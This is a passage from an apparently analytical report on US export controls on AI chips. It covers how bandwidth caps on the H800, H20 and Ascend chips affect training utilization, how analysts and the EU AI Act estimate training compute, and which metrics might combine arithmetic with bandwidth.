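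Pangu's 30.0% utilization is hard to compare with V3's figures. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that the cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second and that the model uses 39 billion parameters per token. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the cluster's throughput was 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put the 910B's peak at 376 trillion FLOP/s, so 6,000 of the chips would be running at 15% of their peak. The same method gives 35% for V3.

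Counting attention in full could explain part of the gap between 15% and 30%, and the team may also have used a lower peak rate. Throughput in tokens per second doesn't depend on either choice. Each 910B processed about 240 tokens per second, compared with 1,540 for each of V3's H800s, and the two models have similar numbers of active parameters. The H800's 16-bit peak is 2.6 times the 910B's, which explains part of the difference. Higher utilization, helped by V3's use of 8-bit arithmetic, explains most of the rest.

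### Why the table does not isolate bandwidth

The restricted A800s have the highest MFU in the table, and V3's restricted H800s reached about twice the MFU of Beam's unrestricted GB300s. Other differences between the runs easily explain these results, so the table doesn't show that restricted chips train better.

Cluster size affects MFU, since 64 chips have much less traffic between servers than 12,288. Mixture-of-experts models do less arithmetic for each byte they send, so most of them are in the lower half of the MFU range. Faster chips also tend to have lower MFU. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* found this for the H100 compared with the slower A100, neither of which has reduced link bandwidth.

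The same chip can also come in different systems. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) used B300s in servers with eight chips on NVLink, and warns against comparing its results with those from 72-chip systems. Its network had an 800-gigabit link for every chip, twice the speed of the network cards in V3's cluster. The paper notes that such a fast network can make a method that sends a lot of data between servers look better than it would on a slower one.

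Developers also choose which utilization figures to publish. Wang and colleagues' 71% is their best result across several models, and many developers publish only their utilization during steady operation.

Software is probably the largest source of variation. The next table shows gains that developers made without changing the type of chip.

| Chips | Model | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 A800 | Up to 66 billion parameters | Processing two microbatches together | 2–29% |
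| H800 | 27 billion | Better scheduling | 24% |
| 64 Ascend 910C | 7 billion, dense | New sharding software | 34% |
| Ascend | Pangu Pro MoE | Several training optimizations | 35% |
| Ascend 910B | Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion | New layout, communication and memory use | 59% |

The A800 gains come from a method much like DeepSeek's DualPipe, but Wang and colleagues avoid its second copy of the weights by giving each chip some early and some late layers, which both microbatches can use. *LazyTrain* (2026), the source for the H800 figure, trained the same 27-billion-parameter model at the same batch size under both systems.

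For the Pangu models, the gains are increases in model FLOPs utilization (MFU). *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports the 35% increase. The 59% increase compares clusters of different sizes, about 4,000 chips and then about 6,000, but the larger cluster should have made high utilization harder to reach.

On an A800, the largest of these software gains is almost five times the 6% loss that the cap is likely to cause. On an H800, a software change can make nearly as much difference as the predicted 27% loss. Comparing laboratories that use different software therefore can't isolate the cap's effect, even if they train similar models.

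### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei makes up for slower chips partly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910 chips and 192 CPUs through a network called the Unified Bus. According to Zuo and colleagues, any chip can communicate directly with any other, and bandwidth does not drop sharply when data leaves a server.

At 752 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the system has a peak of 289 quadrillion FLOP/s, about 1.8 times that of 72 B200s, but it uses more than five times as many chips.

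The 910C's links are fast relative to its arithmetic. For the GPT-3 example with eight-way tensor parallelism, communication would take 0.24 times as long as computation on the 910C, compared with 0.28 on the H100 and 0.63 on the H800. Blablová and Rahman list a lower bandwidth for the 910C (540 GB/s instead of 784), which would raise its ratio to 0.35. With either bandwidth, the links should slow training much less than on an H800.

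Huawei's published efficiency figures for the system cover running models, not training them. With DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model the same size as V3, each chip processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, that is about 33% of the chip's 8-bit peak. Each chip generated text at 1,943 tokens per second, just under 10% of its peak. Zuo and colleagues report that both results beat published figures for the H100 and H800 in tokens per unit of peak arithmetic. The 910C has an advantage on this measure in text generation because it has more memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic.

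Training results are less impressive. Sun and colleagues' 505-billion-parameter run used 384 Ascend 910Cs in Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD hardware and reached an MFU of 19.1%. They divide the time as follows:

| Activity | Share of step |
|---|---|
| Computation | 65.1% |
| Exposed communication to and from experts | 19.5% |
| Exposed communication for the optimizer | 7.8% |
| Other exposed communication | 4.1% |
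| Idle time | 3.5% |

If the chips had never waited for data or stood idle, MFU would have been 29% (19.1 ÷ 0.651). Most of the loss therefore happened while the chips were computing. Part of this loss came from limited memory. The software recomputed the activations of 47 of the 51 layers instead of storing them all, and MFU doesn't count repeated work. With that work included, the chips ran at about 38% of their peak while computing. The breakdown doesn't separate the remaining causes, such as inefficient programs and operations limited by memory bandwidth.

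Inefficient software also accounts for part of the time spent on communication. In a smaller test on 16 dies (each 910C contains two), Sun and colleagues compared their program with a standard one that sent the same amount of data. The standard program often sent blocks whose length was not a multiple of 512 bytes, and these moved at half the speed of aligned blocks. Over the same links, the new program reached 125 GB/s and the standard one 57 GB/s, a factor of 2.2. Nvidia reduced the H100's NVLink bandwidth by about the same factor to make the H800.

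The 910C can reach considerably higher utilization on easier workloads. On the dense 7-billion-parameter model, Sun and colleagues' software raised MFU from 35.7% to 48.0%. They ran each system only once, but each run lasted 1,000 steps and speed varied little from step to step.

Another common measure of the 910C, a DeepSeek test in which it reached about 60% of the H100's performance, can be interpreted in two ways. Blablová and Rahman, who cite the test, take 60% of the H100's peak, which gives 593 trillion FLOP/s, or about 80% of the 910C's peak. But they also report that the H100 itself reaches only 700–750 trillion FLOP/s in large matrix multiplications. If DeepSeek compared measured speeds, the 910C ran at 420–450 trillion FLOP/s, or 56–60% of its peak.

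Crashes also take up training time that steady-state MFU doesn't reflect. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often say Huawei's software is unstable and crashes frequently, and that Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help adapt their programs. They also mention poor utilization in large Huawei clusters, but give no failure rates. Restarts lowered Beam's average MFU by about 14% on Nvidia hardware. The published figures aren't enough to estimate the equivalent loss for a large Ascend run.

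### The dispute over the 2022 cap

Many people in the industry thought from the start that the interconnect cap would do little to slow Chinese developers. In April 2023, Tencent estimated that H800s would cut the training time for its largest model from 11 days to four. Charlie Chai, an analyst in Shanghai, told Reuters that Chinese AI companies seemed to consider the handicap "relatively small and manageable". Rao expected better algorithms to get around the cap for perhaps ten years.

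Later evidence mostly supports them. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a similar reason for dropping the cap in October 2023. A year later, DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s at a utilization similar to Llama 3.1's on H100s, though the two are different kinds of model.

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that better software has made hardware controls futile. Their main example is Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model trained on H20s, according to its documentation. The H20 has slower arithmetic than the H100 but the same NVLink bandwidth, so the example shows that a developer can work with slow arithmetic but doesn't show whether one can work with slow links. They also put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, which greatly overstates its arithmetic speed.

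Others countered that the cap raised costs and would become more restrictive over time. Nvidia said that the rules required "an expanding gap" between its products for China and for other markets. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, expected that gap to grow quickly because training requirements were doubling every six to 12 months. Cade Daniel, an engineer at the software company Anyscale, called the restriction noticeable but not devastating. He thought it would have mattered much more if developers had still expected models to keep growing.

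Reuters also reported that the H800 could double some costs, and one anonymous source gave the example of a training run costing $20 million instead of $10 million. Slower links alone are very unlikely to have doubled costs, because an H800 would take twice as long as an H100 only if exposed NVLink traffic on the H100 took four times as long as everything else. High prices or a shortage of chips could have had a larger effect.

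Tencent's president, Martin Lau, was also concerned about supply in November 2023, after the United States had banned the H800 too. He said the company had enough Nvidia chips for at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan model, but would have to use them more efficiently and look for Chinese alternatives (Fortune, 2023). His remarks are good evidence that the 2023 ban mattered, but they provide little evidence about the effect of the 2022 cap.

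The two sides were partly answering different questions. Chinese developers could clearly still train strong models on chips with slower links, but they probably needed extra time, hardware or engineering to do it. Even the full 27% would have been a modest delay by the standards of the field. If compute in the largest training runs grows 4.2-fold a year, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, 27% is about two months of growth.

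Dally's prediction was never properly tested, because the bureau dropped the cap after a year, before Nvidia released the faster chips that the cap would have constrained most.

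## Which compute figures the controls distort, and by how much

Analysts use FLOP to express several things, including the computation used to train a model, the capacity of a developer's cluster and the combined capacity of a country's AI chips. Slower interconnects and memory affect these figures differently, because only some of them depend on how much of the chips' capacity was used.

| Figure | How analysts calculate it | Main source of error |
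|---|---|---|
| Model count | 6 × active parameters × training tokens | What the analyst includes |
| Hardware count | Chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilization | The assumed utilization |
| Benchmark estimate | Comparing a model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known | Differences in learning per operation |
| Chip stock | Chips × peak FLOP/s, often expressed as a number of H100s | The workload |

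### Operations counted from the model

A cap on interconnect or memory bandwidth doesn't change a model count, which is the training compute calculated from a model and its training data. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP on H800s. The same model and data would have required the same number of operations on H100s or Huawei's chips, and only the chip-hours would have differed. A model count therefore doesn't measure how much extra time or hardware a developer needed because of a cap.

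The worst mistakes in model counts come from using total parameters instead of active ones, not from hardware. This would make the result 18 times too high for V3 and 33 times too high for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Epoch AI, which estimates training compute for a database of notable models, counts only the active experts.

### Runs estimated from chips and time

If an analyst knows the chips, the running time and the right peak rate, the error in a hardware count depends only on utilization:

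estimated compute ÷ achieved compute = assumed utilization ÷ actual utilization

Suppose a run would reach 40% utilization on H100s. With tensor parallelism and no overlap between communication and computation, the H800's slower NVLink would reduce this to about 31.5%. An analyst who assumed 40% for the H800 would overestimate the run's compute by 27%.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because estimates based on hardware usually require a guess about utilization. If a developer doesn't report utilization, Epoch AI estimates it from comparable models of the same period. It says 30–50% is typical for large distributed runs. One of its examples is the image model ImageGPT, which took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip. That comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at 30% utilization and 1.35 × 10^22 at 50%.

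The cap's possible effect is therefore about as large as the uncertainty that analysts already accept, and small compared with the error margins in Epoch AI's database. The database's highest confidence grade means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate, and its lowest grade allows a factor of 31.

The next table shows what would happen if an analyst assumed 40% and the 16-bit peak for several documented runs.

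| Run | Chips | Actual utilization | Estimate ÷ achieved compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaScale | A100 generation | 55.2% | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 | H100 | 38–43% | 0.93–1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | H800 | 38.9% | 1.03 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Ascend 910B | 30.0% | 1.33 |
| Beam, pretraining with restarts | GB300 | 18% | 2.2 |
| Olmo 3, reasoning post-training | H100 | About 1.4% | About 29 |

The estimate for V3 is among the most accurate, even though DeepSeek trained it on restricted chips. The largest error by far is for reinforcement learning on unrestricted H100s, which spent most of their time generating text. The 1.4% figure is a rough lower estimate, but no plausible correction would bring it near 40%.

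Assuming the wrong precision can also cause a larger error than ignoring the cap. Using the H800's 8-bit peak and assuming 40% utilization would give about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, twice the actual figure. Epoch AI cites a medical language model whose developers did not report the precision or whether they used the chip's matrix units, which left a fourfold uncertainty in the compute estimate.

Better data on utilization would help, but few developers publish it. Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models when it analyzed what drives growth in training compute. Estimated utilization rose about 1.1-fold a year, and Epoch AI left it out of the breakdown because the sample and the trend were both small.

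### How the EU tells developers to count

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators may classify a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers two methods for estimating that compute, the hardware count and the model count.

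| | Epoch AI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred method | Counting operations | Either |
| Utilization | Reported, or taken from comparable models | The developer's estimate |
| Adjustment for precision | None | None |
| Fine-tuning | Recorded separately | Included |
| Accuracy | Graded, within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 | Within 30% of the reported estimate |

The Commission tells developers to include the compute for generating private synthetic data, even data they later discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. This rule appears to cover the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning. Developers can leave out the compute for evaluating models, training separate reward models, and recomputing activations to save memory.

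Recomputation doesn't count toward training compute, so MFU is the right measure of utilization for the hardware method. The guidelines specify only the average "GPU utilisation", but monitoring software reports a much higher figure under the same name.

One of the European Commission's examples suggests how easily a hardware count can be wrong. A language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 H100-hours to train, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilization. By the formula for dense models, that much compute would be enough to train it on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as in any of the Commission's other examples. Actual utilization was probably far below 50%, or the chip-hours included other work.

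If slower links inflated a compute estimate by 27%, the error would fall within the Commission's margin, because it would be only 21% of the estimate. But small errors matter near the threshold. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, V4-Pro's pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. For V3, DeepSeek's more detailed count was about 12% higher than this rule's. The same difference would put V4-Pro above the threshold, at about 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP, before counting any fine-tuning or synthetic data.

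Beam's training compute is harder for an outsider to estimate from hardware. Reflection's four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300s come to about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP of nominal compute. This stage alone would be more than twice the 10^25 FLOP threshold at 40% utilization, but less than a third of it at 5%. Since pretraining took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total exceeds the threshold only if utilization in reinforcement learning was above roughly 9%. Reflection itself could avoid guessing utilization by counting the tokens it generated and trained on.

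According to the European Commission's summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but they reflect how the Commission interprets the law and will guide its enforcement. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. Its website still offered the July 2025 version of the guidelines that August.

The threshold itself may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were about to cross the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had asked it to.

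### The H100, H800 and H20 under three workloads

A chip's peak rate is fixed, but its value for training depends on the workload. The next table gives the speed of one H800 or H20 relative to one H100. The ranges come from the earlier calculations of link delays and memory limits and from Yan and colleagues' measurements.

| Workload | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal FLOP, any workload | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
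| Dense pretraining with tensor parallelism | 1 | 0.79–1.00 | 0.11–0.18 |
| Model redesigned for slow links | 1 | 0.85–1.00 | 0.11–0.15 |
| Reinforcement learning, 90% of H100 time on generation | 1 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.37–0.71 |

Nominal FLOP can overstate the H800's training value but not understate it. In dense pretraining, it overstates the value by up to 27%, depending on how much communication overlaps with computation. The second workload is a design like V3's, which sends little data over NVLink. The low end of 0.85 assumes that an H100 could use for arithmetic all the processing units that DeepSeek set aside for communication, which is unlikely. In reinforcement learning, the NVLink bandwidth cap slows only the short training phase, as long as generation doesn't depend heavily on NVLink.

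The H20's nominal compute, 0.15 times the H100's, can understate or overstate its relative speed in pretraining. In theory, with tensor parallelism, communication takes up a smaller share of each step on the H20 than on the H100, so the H20 could run at up to 0.18 times the H100's speed. Yan and colleagues' measurements on small models imply a ratio of only 0.11.

In reinforcement learning dominated by generation, nominal FLOP understates the H20's effective compute by a factor of 2.5 to 4.7. The factor is 4.7 if memory bandwidth limits generation on both chips, and 2.5 if answers are generated in batches of 100. Yan and colleagues' measurements give a factor of 3.6.

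Unrestricted chips have the same problem. As IFP explains, the H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but uses the same logic die, so the two chips have equal nominal compute. In the reinforcement-learning workload, the H200 would be about 1.37 times as fast as the H100 if memory bandwidth limited generation. CFR, a US think tank, credits the H200 with over six times the H20's processing power, but under the same assumptions the H200 would be only about 1.9 times as fast as the H20 in this workload.

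### National stocks in H100 equivalents

In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, one H100 equivalent (H100e) is the peak 8-bit arithmetic rate of one H100. A chip with twice that rate counts as two H100e. Epoch AI considers operations per second the most useful single metric, but calls H100e "an imperfect proxy" because it relies on specifications.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in 2026, estimates that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. They reach about a million of these through the cloud. The total includes roughly 116,000 H800s, each counted as one H100e, and 1.5 million H20s, which together count as only 224,000 H100e.

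The workload table gives very different corrections for the H800 and the H20. If every H800 did dense pretraining at the bottom of its range, the total would fall by about 25,000 H100e, or less than 1%. If every H20 did reinforcement learning, the total would rise by 330,000 to 840,000 H100e, or 12–30%, with all other chips at their nominal value. ChinaTalk itself cites the H20 as evidence of the H100e unit's shortcomings.

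IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) compares national totals in B300 equivalents, using TPP. By that measure, an H20 counts as 15% of an H100, yet IFP notes that the H20 outperforms the H100 at running models.

Peak arithmetic is a better guide for the B30A, the main subject of IFP's analysis and a chip Nvidia was reportedly planning for China. Its expected arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth were both half the B300's, so IFP saw little reason to expect a large difference in utilization. IFP estimated that a B30A cluster matching a B300 cluster in both attributes would cost 1.24 times as much, mostly because twice as many chips need twice as much networking hardware. When a policy scales down a chip's attributes together, nominal compute remains a reasonable guide to the chip's value.

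Blablová and Rahman calculate that the Ascend chips available in 2025 could theoretically perform about 10^28 operations a year. At the 30% utilization Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE, they would perform about 3 × 10^27. No single developer could use even that much to train a model, because many companies share the chips and use a substantial portion of them to run finished models.

### The Lucas critique

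In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas warned that a relation measured under one policy may not hold under another, because people adapt. For example, past data might show that unemployment falls when inflation rises. But if a government raised inflation to create jobs, workers and companies would come to expect the higher prices and adjust their wages and plans, and the old relation might disappear.

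Estimates of AI compute rely partly on a chip's peak arithmetic rate rising with its other attributes, such as link and memory speed. This generally held for Nvidia's datacenter chips before October 2022, so peak FLOP/s could stand in for overall quality. Export limits gave Nvidia a reason to reduce some of these attributes without reducing the others, so the H20's arithmetic rate is a poor guide to how fast it generates text.

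The relation between link speed and utilization also depends on how developers divide a model among chips. If they kept an eight-way tensor-parallel layout, moving from the H100 to the H800 would reduce their throughput by up to 21%. But they can divide each layer among fewer chips or, like DeepSeek, train without tensor parallelism. A forecast based on the eight-way layout would then overstate the effect of the cap on link speed.

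Developers also design models around hardware limits. DeepSeek limited how many servers each token could reach in V3, and Huawei's Pangu team chose its model's dimensions by simulating Huawei's chips. Average utilization for dense models on A100s is therefore a poor guide to that of either model. Developers can also assign chips to different jobs, such as using H20s to generate answers and H800s to train on them, so the output of a fixed stock of chips can change.

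The number of operations that a given model and dataset require is not open to Lucas's objection, because it follows from arithmetic and does not depend on anyone's behavior. A hardware-based compute estimate also avoids the objection if the developer measured utilization during the run, but not if an analyst used a utilization figure from runs under another policy.

The controls can still distort forecasts of training compute based on parameter and token counts. A developer with slower chips might choose a smaller model, fewer tokens or a sparser design. The figure of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token would still hold, but a projection of how many parameters and tokens the developer will choose could be wrong.

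Developers can adapt to bandwidth limits only so far, because some data must move however they divide the work. The H800 left enough bandwidth for several good layouts, but a limit of 1 GB/s on all traffic leaving a set of 256 chips would rule out most of them.

### Whether learning per operation changes

A design that suits slow links might recover lost utilization but reduce how much the model learns per operation. A redesign that raises the H800's relative speed from 0.79 to 1.00 speeds up learning overall only if learning per operation falls by less than 21%.

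No published experiment has measured this tradeoff for V3 as a whole. In DeepSeek's trials of 8-bit arithmetic on smaller models, training loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. Even a difference that small matters, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so a 0.25% higher loss is equivalent to training with about 5% less compute. The speedup from 8-bit arithmetic easily outweighs this reduction, but an operation count doesn't account for the reduction.

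Learning per operation can also improve. Mixture-of-experts models usually reach a given loss with less compute than dense ones, which is a major reason developers use them on unrestricted chips too. If export controls led a developer to adopt such a model sooner, its effective compute could rise even as its utilization fell. Most tests of training methods that synchronize rarely have found little or no drop in quality at equal FLOP, though some found larger drops. The evidence doesn't support a standard correction to effective compute in either direction.

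This uncertainty matters most for benchmark estimates. When a developer reveals too little to calculate compute from the model or the hardware, Epoch AI can fit curves relating training compute to test scores for models whose compute is known, then find the compute that matches the new model's scores. If the new model's training methods are 1.5 times as efficient as those of the reference models, the estimate will be about 50% too high and closer to effective compute than to achieved compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by using reference models of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it used those at least about as efficient as Llama 3. A developer that adapts its methods to export controls may still differ in efficiency from that group.

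### The case for nominal FLOP

An analyst can calculate nominal compute from the number of chips, a public data sheet and, for a training run, its length. Two people with the same inputs will get the same answer. Adjusting for utilization requires figures that developers often keep secret, and adjusting for workload also requires knowing how developers will use their chips.

The errors may also be small compared with the other uncertainties in analysts' estimates. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of a single smuggling case. That increase is almost three times the largest correction for all of China's H800s.

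Compute growth soon exceeds errors of this size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite a rate of 4.2-fold a year for the largest models' training compute, which means it rises tenfold in about 19 months. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a 27% error equals about three months of growth. According to a forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, utilization in large training runs has varied by less than a factor of two over six years. It varies threefold across the pretraining runs in the utilization table, but even that is small on a chart where compute grows by several powers of ten.

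Such errors are also too small to erase large differences between countries or sites. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page put the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data center. If Huawei's figure were doubled, the largest data center would still have about seven times as much capacity.

### The case against nominal FLOP

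Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 around the attributes that US rules measured, so errors in compute figures are concentrated in the chips it sold to China. These errors are systematic, so collecting more data on chip sales would not average them out. A single discount would not correct them either, because the H800 needs a lower rating for some pretraining and the H20 needs a much higher one for generation.

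Changes in the mix of chips can also distort trends. If a developer replaces each H800 with six H20s, its nominal compute falls by 10%, but its capacity for reinforcement learning dominated by generation more than triples, according to Yan and colleagues' measurements. Such training can take more chip time than pretraining, as it did for Beam.

Officials also face decisions that a long-run trend can't settle, such as whether to license a particular chip. For the H20, TPP alone was a poor basis for that decision. Rapid growth doesn't help with comparisons between countries either. If two countries' chip stocks both grow tenfold, a fourfold error in the value of one country's chips distorts their ratio as much as before.

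## Measures that combine arithmetic with bandwidth

Because TPP does not measure memory or link speed, researchers and governments have tried to account for bandwidth by adding limits on a chip's design, comparing the cost of equally capable clusters, timing chips on a fixed task, and writing rules with thresholds for several attributes. Each approach requires choosing how much bandwidth counts relative to arithmetic, and the best choice depends on the work the chips will do.

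### Adding design limits to TPP

Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, studied how export rules affect chip design and the speed at which chips run language models. The rules limit TPP, the bandwidth between a chip and other devices, and performance density. Ning and Wentzlaff compared many combinations of chip parameters to find the fastest designs that comply.

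The optimized designs processed prompts (prefill) 4% faster than a restricted baseline chip and generated text (decode) 27% faster. Decode probably gained more because TPP caps the arithmetic that prefill needs, while none of the three quantities directly limits the memory bandwidth that decode needs.

The rules also make chips more expensive to manufacture, according to *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability* (Ning, 2025), a talk on the same research. The density test is one likely cause. At the H100's density of 19.4, a chip with the H20's TPP of 2,368 would need about 122 square millimeters of silicon, but it needs at least 740 to get below the density limit of 3.2. A designer can fill the extra area with on-chip memory, which TPP does not count and which may make the chip faster.

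Ning and Wentzlaff propose adding architectural constraints to the existing metrics. Designs that a metric treats as alike can still differ in predicted speed, and the distribution of those speeds was up to 42.4 times narrower with the combined metrics than with theoretical arithmetic performance alone. A narrower distribution lets a regulator predict a chip's speed more accurately from its specifications.

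A simplified example shows how such a large ratio can arise. Suppose some designs have equal TPP but memory bandwidths from 1 to 4 terabytes per second. To generate one token with a 7-billion-parameter model, each must read 14 gigabytes of weights, which takes 3.5 to 14 milliseconds, a range of 10.5 milliseconds. Among designs with bandwidths from 3.74 to 4 terabytes per second, the range is only 0.24 milliseconds, about 43 times narrower.

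A metric that includes the bottleneck can therefore produce a very large ratio, which grows when the original group of designs is more varied. The 42.4 figure is also a best case, and it applies to running models, not training them. It is relevant to the generation phase of reinforcement learning, but a memory constraint would narrow the range much less in pretraining.

Ning and Wentzlaff also suggest distinguishing datacenter chips from other chips by their architecture. The 2023 rule distinguishes them by whether a company "designed or marketed" a chip for datacenters, and a seller can change its marketing without changing the chip. They argue that policymakers could instead write specifications that steer companies toward gaming chips with inherently limited AI performance.

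Most data sheets list memory bandwidth, but other design parameters are harder for outsiders to find. CSET could not calculate the performance density of some processors because it could not find their die area. Del Sozzo and colleagues left the HBM rule out of their analysis of export controls because the area of HBM packages is not public.

### Two chips with the same TPP

A bandwidth-weighted score can rank two chips differently depending on whether it uses memory or interconnect bandwidth. For example, an H100 and a hypothetical H200 with NVLink cut to the H800's 400 GB/s would both have a TPP of 15,824, but the H200 would have faster memory and slower links.

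One simple score multiplies the chips' attributes relative to the H100, each raised to a power that represents its weight:

score = arithmetic^a × memory bandwidth^m × NVLink bandwidth^n, where a + m + n = 1

The table compares two versions of this score with the speeds calculated from the earlier formulas. It assumes that memory bandwidth limits generation, and that training uses eight-way tensor parallelism on a GPT-3-sized model with no overlap between communication and computation.

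| | H100 | H200 with slower NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,824 | 15,824 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,800 |
| NVLink bandwidth (GB/s, both directions) | 900 | 400 |
| Score: half arithmetic, half memory | 1 | 1.20 |
| Score: half arithmetic, a quarter each for memory and NVLink | 1 | 0.89 |
| Speed in generation | 1 | 1.43 |
| Speed in pretraining | 1 | 0.79 |
| Speed in reinforcement learning, 90% of H100 time on generation | 1 | 1.32 |

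The modified H200 is 43% faster at generation but 21% slower at pretraining. In reinforcement learning, it is faster overall if generation takes more than about 48% of the time on an H100. A regulator using one score for all these workloads would have to guess how buyers will divide their chips' time among them.

A chip designer could exploit either set of weights. If a rule capped the second score at 0.9, Nvidia could legally sell the modified H200, even though it generates text much faster than the H100. Buyers could then avoid most of the pretraining penalty by splitting the model so that little data crosses NVLink, as DeepSeek did with V3.

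### Comparing clusters by cost

A buyer can often make up for slower chips by buying more of them. Another way to measure a restricted chip is therefore the cost of using it to match a better cluster, including chips, networking and electricity.

IFP's estimate that a B30A cluster would cost 1.24 times as much as an equivalent B300 cluster assumes that two B30A servers match one B300 server. The two B30A servers would together cost 1.1 times as much as the B300 server, need twice the networking hardware and use about 0.8 times the energy. Epoch AI's data on 41 training clusters suggest that servers account for 71% of the cost, networking for 19% and energy for 10%:

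relative cost = 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

The server price is the least certain part of this estimate. IFP expected a B30A to cost $22,500 and a B300 $53,000, so two B30As would be cheaper than one B300. But it assumed, based on prices for H20 servers, that an eight-chip B30A server would cost 13 times as much as one B30A, while a B300 server would cost only 10 times as much as one B300. If the multiple were 10 for both, the relative cost would be 1.06.

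IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that training on H200s costs about 50% more than training on B300s. The estimate compares clusters matched only on 8-bit arithmetic and treats memory bandwidth separately. According to IFP's server specifications, an eight-chip B300 server provides 36 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits and 64 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and rents for $41.24 an hour. An H200 server provides 16 petaFLOP/s and 38.4 terabytes per second for $22.58 an hour.

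The next table uses these figures and the same cost shares, with costs scaled so that a B300 cluster equals 1. It also includes the V100, an older Nvidia chip that needs no export license. The V100 lacks fast 8-bit arithmetic, so the table uses its 16-bit rate.

| What the clusters match on | H200 servers per B300 server | Cost with H200s | V100 servers per B300 server | Cost with V100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
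| Memory bandwidth | 1.67 | 1.08 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2.25 | 1.45 | 36 | 10 |
| Both | 2.25 | 1.45 | 36 | 10 |
| The B300's 4-bit arithmetic | 6.75 | 4.4 | 108 | 30 |

Counting memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic does not change the H200's cost, because an H200 cluster with enough arithmetic already has 35% more memory bandwidth than it needs. A developer who mainly generates text could buy fewer H200 servers and pay only 8% more than for B300s. The workload matters even more for the V100, which costs ten times as much as the B300 for equal arithmetic but only twice as much for equal memory bandwidth.

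The last row shows the effect of number formats. B300 and B200 servers have the same 8-bit arithmetic and memory bandwidth, but the B300's 4-bit rate is 50% higher. By IFP's figures, this raises its TPP from 36,000 to 54,000. Nvidia could therefore lower the B300's TPP by a third, without slowing 8-bit training, by removing the extra 4-bit capacity. IFP reported in December 2025 that no flagship model was known to have used 4-bit arithmetic in a way that benefits from this extra speed.

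IFP matches peak rates, so these comparisons depend on equal utilization. Equal utilization is less certain for the H200 than for the B30A, particularly if the B300s are in racks that connect 72 chips by NVLink instead of eight. IFP compares eight-chip servers and assumes that larger NVLink groups would not change relative costs much.

An outsider also needs reliable prices and specifications. IFP used reported purchase prices for the B30A and cloud rental prices for the H200, so the two premiums are not strictly comparable. Its server list also gives eight A100s a combined 16-bit rate of 5 petaFLOP/s. That is twice their ordinary peak of 2.5 petaFLOP/s, so the figure probably includes the doubling for sparse matrices. Using it would make an A100 cluster look much cheaper than it is.

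A chip's price can also change without any change in its performance. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the US government would take a 25% fee on H200 and MI325X sales to China, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. If the fee made H200 servers 25% more expensive, the H200 cluster's relative cost would rise from 1.45 to 1.67, but the cluster would train models just as fast. A chipmaker could also make a powerful chip look less threatening on this measure by charging more for it, and the Chinese government could offset the higher price with subsidies.

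### Timing chips on a fixed task

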